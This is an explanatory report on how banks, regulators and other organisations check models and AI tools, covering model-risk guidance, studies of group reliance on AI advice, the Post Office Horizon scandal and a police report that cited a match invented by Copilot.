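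A bank that uses a supplier's credit-scoring model could resubmit 500 old applications with one detail changed, such as the length of time in a job, and see how much the scores move. This test can reveal an absurd or unlawful pattern without access to the formula. But it can't cover every case, because a model with only 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million possible combinations, and a fault may appear in just a few of them.

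In the 2011 guidance, regulators also asked banks to plan for losing the product and to keep as much knowledge of it in-house as possible. The 2026 version has less detail on suppliers but keeps the main principle. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but they still treat validation, by the bank's own staff or outsiders, as an important part of managing the risk.

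### What changed in 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly concerned | Those with at least $1 billion in assets, in the FDIC's version | Those with more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | A broad range of quantitative methods | Complex quantitative methods, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without an underlying theory |
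| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |

The change to independence is smaller than the table suggests, because the new definition of effective challenge still calls for "sufficient independence". Independence is easier for a supervisor to check than rigour, even though a separate department can do a poor review and a close colleague a good one. The supervisor can see at a glance who reports to whom, but has to read the reviews to judge their rigour.

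The guidance is also less binding than outsiders might expect. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) tells banks that supervisors won't criticise them for not complying. The notice that accompanied the FDIC's release, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is slightly more careful, saying that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. The agencies can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

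The three agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) because they are new and changing fast. Each bank has to determine the controls through its own risk management. This is awkward because language models are among the tools that bank staff are least able to evaluate. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* quoted unnamed sources as saying that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess that use.

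The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may check whether a person approves consequential decisions, whether the bank tests its controls, and whether it can suspend a system and reverse harmful actions.

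How much control a system needs depends largely on what it could do. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the OCC's example that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. That seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the April definition, which could exclude such an agent as too simple to count as a model.

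The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. US supervisors have therefore not extended the 2026 model guidance to language models, though a bank can still apply the same discipline. For example, if a language model drafts summaries of loan applications, someone outside the lending team with the authority to stop the drafting could compare a random sample with the full files and count the errors and omissions.

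### Two regulators in the UK

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, published its own five principles in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23. One of them is independent validation. The statement applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative output, so it could include a language model that sorts customers' complaints. The US definition covers only quantitative estimates.

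The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, took a less formal approach and published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. The examples cover generative and agentic AI. They also apply to tools that firms buy or that come embedded in other systems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the examples create no new regulatory expectations.

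Several of the FCA's criticisms concern firms that lacked clear procedures for challenging the use of AI. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI.

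The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA cited as good practice a firm whose independent ethics panel reviews proposed uses before deployment. The description doesn't show that the panel's members can analyse a model or block one.

The PRA's statement is more useful to a bank designing a validation team, while the FCA's examples focus on what happens to customers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA is concerned about firms that explain how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes. An independent reviewer can make the same mistake by approving a model's mathematics without asking whether customers understand the letters it produces.

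Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 86% of 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents don't represent the whole sector.

### The cost, and what a small firm can do

A validation costs roughly the same however much money depends on the model. Suppose it takes a specialist 20 days at $1,500 a day, or $30,000. That is trivial for a bank using the model on $5 billion of loans, but for a lender with $5 million of loans it is 0.6% of the portfolio, which may be a large part of the year's profit.

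Qualified validators may also be hard to find. They need both technical skill and knowledge of the business, and people with both could probably get jobs building models instead. It is unclear how scarce they are. Hiring outsiders helps, but they take time to learn a bank's data and systems. The 2011 guidance also asked for someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the outsiders' work, so the bank still needs some expertise on staff.

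Supervisors have mostly responded by asking less of small banks. The OCC had already clarified that community banks don't have to validate models every year, and *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* adds that examiners won't criticise a bank solely for how often it validates if its approach suits its risks. This is reasonable given the cost of validation, but customers of a small bank can lose as much from a bad model as customers of a large one.

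A small firm can still provide some of the three conditions with few resources. Influence may be the easiest, since it needs only a written rule that a named person can stop the use of a tool until someone has dealt with her objection. For the incentive, the firm should choose someone who neither selected the tool nor gains from the time it saves, such as a partner from another department in a five-partner law firm. Competence is the hardest to provide. She could run the tool on 30 closed files and compare its output with the finished work, but even if she found no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be about 10%.

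Firms that use the same product could share the cost of hiring a specialist to examine its design. Each firm would still need to test the product on its own cases.

When a firm can't afford a proper validation, it can limit the damage from a wrong output. The 2011 guidance called for compensating controls when a bank couldn't validate a model before using it. A small lender might use its model only for loans under $20,000, or set aside money for 3% of loans to default when the model predicts 2%. The agencies warned that such margins are no excuse for failing to improve a model. A 3% reserve would also have been too small in the earlier example, where 4% of loans defaulted. The limit on loan size is more dependable because it caps the loss on any one loan even if the model is badly wrong.

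## Whether groups question AI advice better than individuals

Few firms can staff a team of model reviewers as a large bank does. Most ask a colleague to check AI-assisted work, or discuss it at a meeting, and assume this makes the work safer to rely on. Whether it does depends largely on how much the second person relies on the first person's judgment.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in AI-assisted reports. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the second reviewer approves whatever the first approved, 30% of errors still get through, and the firm has paid for two reviews. In general,

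share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those the second also misses.

If one careful reviewer misses 30% of the errors in a report, a second who reads quickly because a colleague has already approved it might miss 70% of those, so 21% get through. The first reviewer may also relax because she expects someone else to check. If she misses 45% and the second misses 70% of those, 31.5% get through, slightly more than with one careful reviewer. Both supervisors at Pinsent Masons approved the first letter, but neither opened the rule.

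Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot, so each reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so each misses 50%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, but both miss (0.1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 13%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. Reviewers tend to miss the same errors when they have the same training or ask the same language model to check the report.

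A second reviewer can also reject good work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each reviewer misses 30% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. A single reviewer lets 15 wrong outputs through and rejects 95 good ones. Two independent reviewers, either of whom can reject an output, let through four or five wrong ones but reject about 180 good ones. To recover the good ones, the reviewers have to discuss their disagreements, which can introduce new mistakes.

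### When discussion increases reliance

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They asked US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that many US states had used. After practice cases with feedback, 93 people each judged six defendants alone, while 92 groups of two or three each discussed six defendants in a chat room until they agreed.

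| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Individuals accepted 63% of right predictions and rejected 47% of wrong ones, so these rates add up to 110%. The groups' rates add up to 108%. Both totals are only slightly above the 100% expected if people ignored the content and accepted right and wrong predictions equally often. Discussion made people follow the AI more often but did not make them better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

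Whether that helps depends on how often the tool is right. Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, so they do better overall if it is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right for 56.7% of the defendants in the pool, which may be why overall accuracy hardly differed between groups and individuals. If the same rates applied to a tool that was right 90% of the time, groups would make 72% of decisions correctly and individuals 61%. On unusual cases where the tool was right only 40% of the time, groups would make 50% correctly and individuals 53%. A firm might therefore see good results from group review for months, then find that groups catch fewer errors than individuals would when the tool starts to fail.

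Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the AI (an average of 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81). In the other situations, confidence did not differ reliably.

The chat logs show that many groups started by discussing the AI's prediction and some used it to settle arguments, which may help explain why groups followed it so often. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Everyone had seen the prediction before forming an opinion, so a group that used it as a tiebreaker may have counted it twice. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's prediction when members hold weak, conflicting opinions and reject it when one member strongly disagrees.

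The experiment is out of date as a guide to today's software, because COMPAS gave predictions without reasons. The participants were also anonymous lay people with a very hard task. In a pilot without AI, people were right only 47.5% of the time, so group members had little knowledge to share. The comparison was also not fully random, because 22 of the 93 people who worked alone had been meant for groups that never formed.

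### Groups that relied on AI less

More recent results suggest the opposite. Natali et al. (2026) gave people logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot. Error rates and participants' own reports suggested that groups relied on the AI less than individuals did.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examines quiz teams with two AI advisers. Teams were more likely to abandon a correct answer when both advisers gave the same wrong one, but they did so only somewhat more than 10% of the time. Under-reliance was the bigger problem. When one adviser agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other adviser's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

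One likely reason for the conflict with the COMPAS experiment is that some answers are easier to prove than others. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the group why the AI is wrong, but nobody could prove that a defendant would not reoffend. If this is right, group review should be better at catching a misquoted rule or a wrong total than a bad forecast. The studies differ in many other ways, though, so this is only a guess.

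There is much less evidence about professionals. Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes a study in which executives forecast Nvidia's share price after either consulting ChatGPT or talking to their peers. Those who talked to peers became more cautious. The study compared talking to peers with consulting ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how a group would treat an AI forecast. It also covered only one stock, and caution may have looked wise only because of how that stock performed.

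### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that the group has to defend it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a second experiment, in which GPT-3.5, an early language model, played that role. The 350 participants, in 120 groups, again predicted reoffending, but this time each member made a private prediction before seeing the AI's.

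The researchers removed Black defendants with few previous offences from the predicting AI's training data to give the AI a blind spot. In the main task, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, GPT-3.5 played that role by challenging either the AI's prediction or the majority's opinion. It either posted three criticisms at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

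Only one of the four versions of the devil's advocate, the one that challenged the AI's prediction and kept replying, made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or probably about six percentage points. It could be luck, since the study tested four versions and the result was barely significant. The gain came mainly from defendants outside the blind spot, and no version significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of wrong predictions.

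GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one might produce better arguments. But GPT-3.5 also had no information about the gap in the training data, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that such information could help. Human dissenters need specific information too, because colleagues can easily brush aside "Are we sure about this?" but can investigate "we have never tested this tool on contracts from Scotland."

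Groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. A manager who asked staff which meetings had gone well might therefore drop the version that worked best.

Research on ordinary groups, which Chiang and colleagues cite, suggests that dissent is more persuasive when the dissenter believes it. If reviewers write down their own conclusions before the meeting, the chair can ask someone who disagreed with the AI to argue against it, and assign a devil's advocate only if nobody disagreed.

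A single objection may be enough to make people feel less pressure to go along with AI advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from panels of AIs. People relied too much on the advice when the panel strongly agreed. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The study tested people advised by several AIs rather than groups of colleagues, so the results may not apply to meetings.

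### Private judgements and private knowledge

Asking each reviewer for a written judgement before the discussion should keep their mistakes more independent. Every group in Chiang's second experiment did this, so the experiment can't show how much it helps. The evidence that it reduces over-reliance comes from studies of individuals, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes that evidence as preliminary. The practice may not add much time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites a study in which people spent about as long on a task whether they saw the AI's advice before or after deciding.

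Reviewers may also know different things, such as the budget for a finance manager and the clients for a caseworker, but people in meetings tend to dwell on what everyone already knows. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a remedy with 138 groups of three lay people, who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the other two lacked, and nobody could identify the best candidate alone.

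In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised objections when a group seemed to agree too soon. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose correctly in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) in each of these conditions, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without GPT-5.

That large improvement may overstate how much the groups' judgement improved. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate. Some unaided groups that counted as wrong may have had two members who chose correctly. The experiment also combined three kinds of help, so it can't show which one mattered. Even when GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of only 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7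 without it.

The groups in Córdova's study had no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so it provides little evidence about reliance on AI advice. It does support asking each reviewer directly what they know that the others don't.

### Disagreeing with senior colleagues

A junior reviewer may spot an error and keep quiet about it. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups of four, with three people playing seniors and one playing a junior. In one condition, a language model posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also privately send the model objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

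The counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The private channel got juniors to participate more, but it lowered their satisfaction and their psychological safety (the belief that they could speak without being punished for it). Counting contributions alone would have made the channel look like a success. Perhaps juniors disliked watching the group discuss their objection as if it came from a machine. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an AI devil's advocate that voiced its own objections. One junior was relieved that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", while another doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision came out the same.

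A simpler measure is to have the most senior person speak last, so that the others can give their opinions without contradicting her. This advice doesn't come from research on AI, and neither Chiang's experiments nor Lee's varied the speaking order.

Aviation and surgery have standard ways for juniors to speak up. In one, the speaker moves from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". Under the two-challenge rule, someone who gets no proper answer to a concern raises it again, and if that fails, takes it to someone with more authority or acts to stop the danger. These techniques deal with colleagues' mistakes in emergencies, so even if they work there, that wouldn't prove they help people challenge a report drafted by AI.

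They are easy to adapt, though. A junior analyst could say "I can't find this figure in the source", then "I'm not comfortable sending the report until we find it", and finally ask the person responsible for the report to hold it back. The team should agree beforehand that this last request stops the report until someone has checked the figure, because otherwise the analyst has no more power than before.

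Reviewers need to know which parts of a report came from AI. Neither supervisor at Pinsent Masons knew that the quoted rule came from AI. But labelling work as AI-generated may make people suspicious of good work, as when second readers in breast screening dismissed a few cancers that AI had correctly flagged.

### A review meeting on one report

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026), Helming and Marsh propose a way to record how staff challenged a chatbot's output. Their guidelines, published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, are for politicians and officials, but other professionals could use them. Each piece of work has a named owner, who keeps a short record of the chatbot's influence, and a named checker, who can send the work back. The method is meant to catch framing as well as factual errors. For example, a chatbot may treat the "best" traffic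 policy as the most efficient one in one answer and the fairest one in another, without either answer being false.

Suppose Nadia, an analyst at a charity, has used a language model to draft a report on whether to close one of three advice centres. The draft recommends closing the Leeds centre because it spends £90 per client, compared with £60 at the others. The director, the finance manager and a junior caseworker will review the draft. The following procedure combines Helming and Marsh's record with the practices described above.

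1. Before using the model, Nadia lists the options and the people affected. In the draft, she marks what the model contributed and attaches the source for every important figure.
2. She sends the reviewers the question and the basic data without the recommendation. Each writes down a provisional answer and a fact that would change it.
3. The reviewers then receive the draft. The finance manager and the caseworker check it separately and don't compare notes.
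4. At the meeting, the caseworker speaks first and the director last. Each person says what they know that the report leaves out. The caseworker explains that Leeds handles housing appeals, which take twice as long as other cases.
5. Someone who reached a different answer argues against closing Leeds. If nobody did, the director assigns the role.
6. If the group can't agree, it identifies the fact in dispute and asks someone to find it out. It doesn't use the model as a tiebreaker.
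7. Nadia completes the record, and the finance manager, as the named checker, decides whether it is good enough. As with effective challenge at a bank, he needs the authority to stop the report.

The separate checks in step 3 also give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose the finance manager finds six errors and the caseworker finds five, with three errors found by both. If their checks are independent and all errors are equally easy to find, the total is about 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. They have found eight different errors, so about two remain. If the same errors are hard for both people to find, more than two probably remain.

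Helming and Marsh want the record to answer three questions, which Nadia might do like this:

| Question | Nadia's record |
|---|---|
| What did the chatbot contribute, and where did it influence the work? | It drafted the comparison of centres and suggested cost per client as the main measure. |
| What did we accept, and what did we doubt? | We accepted the rent figures after checking the leases. We rejected cost per client because Leeds takes longer cases. |
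| What other framings or options did we consider? | We compared cost per hour of advice and looked at sharing premises. |

If the finance manager had also asked a chatbot and got the same recommendation, Helming and Marsh would treat the similarity as shared influence, not independent agreement. They also suggest periodically reviewing a sample of outputs and records. A team that keeps finding the same omission, such as a group of clients missing from the model's answers, can note the omission in its guidance.

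Helming and Marsh report no evaluation of their method. Staff could easily fill in the record to justify a decision they had already made. A charity could test the whole procedure by planting the same five errors in copies of an old report, having some teams use the procedure and others their usual review, and comparing how many errors each team finds. It should also count the correct statements each team rejects.

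If four people each spend two hours on the meeting at £60 an hour, it costs £480, so it isn't worth holding for every document. Where a serious error would cost £50,000, the meetings pay for themselves if they catch about one otherwise missed error per 100 reports. For a routine letter, one person who opens the sources is probably better value than four people who discuss the letter without opening them.

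## Staff who could not question the computer

The finance manager who checks Nadia's report can stop it if he finds a mistake. The people who ran Britain's post office branches had no such power over Horizon, the computer system that kept their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the operator responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of them.

Horizon was conventional accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, not AI, and it had ordinary programming errors, so the case is not evidence of how often AI tools go wrong. Many operators suspected the computer was at fault, so their trust in Horizon was better calibrated than the Post Office's, but for years this made no difference.

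### The convictions and the inquiry

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Most branches belong to self-employed subpostmasters. Around 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted between 2000 and 2013, according to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that only 50 to 60 avoided conviction and about 236 went to prison. Many others lost their contracts or repaid money they had never taken.

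Courts quashed the first convictions in 2020, and Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash many more at once. The Act quashed 611, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered official letters about their convictions, and a lawyer for claimants suggested that many were unable to reply because of trauma and mistrust. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Lord Beamish describes a postmistress prosecuted in 1998 who did not receive the letter overturning her conviction until February 2026.

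The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, released the first volume of his report in July 2025. It deals with the harm to victims and their compensation, and The Independent headlined its story *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. But Sir Wyn found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (8 July 2026), he wrote that the other five volumes were still some months away, partly because he must let the people he criticises respond first. In mid-November the inquiry's website still listed only the first volume.

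The most detailed findings about the software therefore come from *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court judgment in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters. Fraser concluded that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

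### Why the operators' doubts did not count

An operator's contract made her liable for losses caused by her own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that she repay shortfalls without first establishing their cause. At the end of each accounting period, she had to declare that her books balanced. If Horizon showed a shortfall she doubted, she could pay it or accept it as a debt, but the screen offered no option to dispute it. The branch couldn't trade normally until she completed the declaration. Some operators entered figures they knew were wrong so that they could open the next morning, which exposed them to charges of false accounting.

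The Post Office had the opposite incentive. Suppose a branch had a £5,000 shortfall and a proper investigation would cost £2,000. If the investigators found a bug, the Post Office would have spent £2,000 to learn that it couldn't collect the £5,000. It did better financially by not investigating, at least until the cases reached the High Court.

The operator also couldn't get the data she needed to prove a fault. She could see her branch's transactions for a limited time, but Fujitsu kept the full logs and the records of known bugs. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and he had to defend himself without a lawyer. In 2007 the judge found that Horizon had been working properly and ordered him to pay about £25,000. He also became liable for the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 and went bankrupt.

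Helpline staff generally handled calls like his separately, and many operators say they were told that nobody else had the problem. Even an honest and competent adviser could have gone wrong by judging each call on its own. Suppose that theft or a mistake at the counter causes large shortfalls in 100 branches in a year, and a bug causes them in another 20. An adviser taking a single call could reason that the operator is probably at fault, since that is true in five cases out of six. If every adviser reasons like this, all 20 victims of the bug get the wrong answer.

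Now suppose the bug occurs only after the screen freezes during a stock transfer, and that 2% of the other shortfalls happen to follow a freeze. Of the 120 shortfalls, 22 would follow a freeze, and the bug would have caused 20 of those (91%). Someone who compared all the reports could tell these operators that the computer probably caused their shortfalls. Each operator has only her own case, so she can't see the pattern however careful she is.

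People outside the Post Office eventually collected the cases. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, began campaigning in 2003. Computer Weekly published seven operators' stories in May 2009, and affected operators formed a group later that year, according to the magazine's article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

The Post Office was also committed to defending the system. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. A note of their meeting, which Fraser considered in his judgment, lists the risks of telling branches about it. These risks included a loss of confidence in Horizon and an effect on court cases in which operators were disputing its data. The Post Office should have re-examined those cases because of the bug, but the possible effect on them became a reason to keep quiet about it.

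In 2013 the Post Office started a weekly call to collect reports of Horizon problems. Soon afterwards Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it on prosecutions, wrote that he had heard of an instruction to destroy the minutes. He advised that the Post Office had a duty to record and keep this material. Error records are of little use if the organisation keeping them is afraid of what they contain. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the independent investigators it had hired. According to Computer Weekly, it spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault.

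Several of these obstacles would have worked against operators even if everyone at the Post Office had been honest, though the remaining volumes and the police investigation may show that some people did lie. Post Office (2025) quotes its current chair, Nigel Railton, as saying that "lots of people made choices over two decades" and that the organisation did not listen to postmasters.

### The presumption that computers work

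Operators also faced an obstacle in court, because the law in England and Wales presumes that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which Parliament repealed in 1999, had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output.

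A defendant can rebut the presumption. The Expert Witness Institute explains that if she shows the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it must prove that it was working correctly. Horizon's operators struggled to show that it may have malfunctioned because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

The presumption also encourages courts to ask how reliable a system is in general, which is the wrong question. In the invented example, the bug affected 20 branches. If there were 10,000 branches in all, 99.8% were unaffected. But prosecutors choose branches with shortfalls, and the bug caused one in six of those shortfalls. A court that heard "99.8% reliable" could easily convict someone who had at least a one in six chance of being innocent.

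The argument for the repeal was reasonable. The Law Commission, which recommended it, thought section 69 imposed a burden without much benefit, since most computer errors were obvious or came from data-entry mistakes. Prosecutors also use computer evidence in huge numbers of routine cases. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that such evidence appears in cases ranging from complex fraud to driving offences. Requiring an expert on the camera's software in every speeding case would soon overwhelm the courts.

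The Ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude what a device merely records. The reform would therefore apply to a calculated shortfall but not to a saved text message. This distinction is sensible, but it will be hard to draw when, for example, a phone automatically enhances a photograph.

Parliament has not settled whether to change the legal presumption about computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that on 11 February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew her amendment and asked the government to find a solution later in the bill's passage. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supports admissibility requirements for computer evidence, partly because of AI and deepfakes. Later in February, with the presumption still in force, GRIP's *UK minister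 hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that Lord Stockwood, a minister, had said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

Bringing back section 69 might not be enough. Fujitsu employees gave evidence in support of Horizon in several prosecutions, and under the old rule they might have certified that it was working. A defendant would gain more from the supplier's list of known faults and the logs for her branch. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the Ministry, regard both section 69 and the presumption as outdated, and warn that reform will fail unless the people affected have the resources to use it. For example, a defendant with a right to inspect the logs may still need to pay someone to read them.

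### A football match that never happened

In 2025, West Midlands Police used false material from an AI tool, though anyone could have found evidence that it was false. The force was advising Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the council and the emergency services, about a match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. The group decided that no Maccabi supporters should attend. The police document supporting that decision referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

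On 6 January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee to correct this. He had learned that the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into widely used office software. Guildford retired within a week of the letter.

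Many people could have challenged the reference. The officer who used Copilot or whoever approved the document could have looked up the fixture. Members of the advisory group could have asked for the source, and West Ham would surely have known whether it had played. Unlike Horizon's operators, none of them needed confidential data, because fixture lists are public and take only a few minutes to check.

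That January, the inspectorate of constabulary, led by Sir Andy Cooke, concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban instead of weighing all the evidence. An officer who already believes that a club's supporters are dangerous has little reason to question another example of trouble. Dutch police had also disputed the force's account of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, so forbidding Copilot would have removed one false item but left the bias in place.

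The other members of the group probably had less reason to check than the police. They relied on the force for intelligence, much as the senior associate at Pinsent Masons relied on the partner's review. The Maccabi supporters, who had the strongest reason to challenge the document, were not represented on the group. In both this case and Horizon, the people who decided whether to believe the computer had little to lose if it was wrong.

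Guildford's first answer to the committee suggests a further weakness. The force took weeks to find out where its own evidence had come from, even though MPs were asking. If someone had noted beside the reference that Copilot had produced it, Guildford would have known before he gave evidence, and the advisory group would have had a reason to look up the match.

### Psychological safety

Staff sometimes have the evidence and still keep quiet. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School has done much of the research on why. Her paper *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". A nurse takes such a risk when she admits a mistake or asks a surgeon to stop. Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety did more to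 learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors. They also tended to perform better.

Psychological safety is easy to confuse with comfort or with trust in a colleague. A team whose members like each other may still avoid disagreement to keep the peace. Psychological safety is also a property of the group, so one outspoken member doesn't show that the others feel able to speak.

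Edmondson came to the idea through a study of medication errors in eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. She attributed this to people in those units being more willing to report and discuss mistakes, while people elsewhere hid them.

Suppose, for example, that one ward makes 20 errors and reports 16 of them, while another makes 40 and reports only eight. A hospital that rewarded low numbers would praise the second ward, and staff in the first would learn to report less. With only eight units, though, Edmondson's study can't rule out that some of the better-led teams really did make more errors. A manager who sees reports go up should find out whether independent checks also find more errors before deciding what the rise means.

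Even confident, senior staff can be ignored. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined how an English hospital responded to doctors' concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse later convicted of murdering babies there. The doctors met some of the same resistance as Horizon's operators, although the case did not involve a computer's output. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report* describes how consultants repeatedly raised concerns while senior managers worried about the hospital's reputation. When the hospital finally entered the matter in its risk register, it scored the risk to its reputation higher than the risk to patients.

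The hospital's reporting system had failed as well. Staff had not recorded some sudden deteriorations and had graded some deaths as less serious than they were, so the board lacked the information it needed, according to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*. A board that hears of no problems needs another way to tell whether the hospital is doing well or its reporting system is failing.

### What surveys of speaking up cannot prove

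Organisations usually measure willingness to speak up with a staff survey. Mondaq reports that the 2025 staff survey in England's National Health Service (NHS) recorded the lowest score for speaking up in five years. The score could have fallen because staff felt less safe, because they had become more aware of unresolved problems, or because different people answered. Staff who fear punishment may also doubt that a survey is anonymous and give a reassuring answer.

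Surveys about AI have the same weaknesses and some others. Someone who says she would challenge a wrong AI result may never have noticed one. If teams that report more psychological safety also report more challenges to AI, safety may have encouraged the challenges, good managers may have encouraged both, or people may feel safe because earlier challenges went well. A good mood can also produce a correlation when the same people answer both questions on the same day.

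Experiments avoid some of these problems, though few have tested whether employees speak up about an AI tool they use at work. Even in an experiment, a survey and a count of objections can give opposite results, as they did for the juniors who objected through a language model in the study by Lee, Hwang and colleagues.

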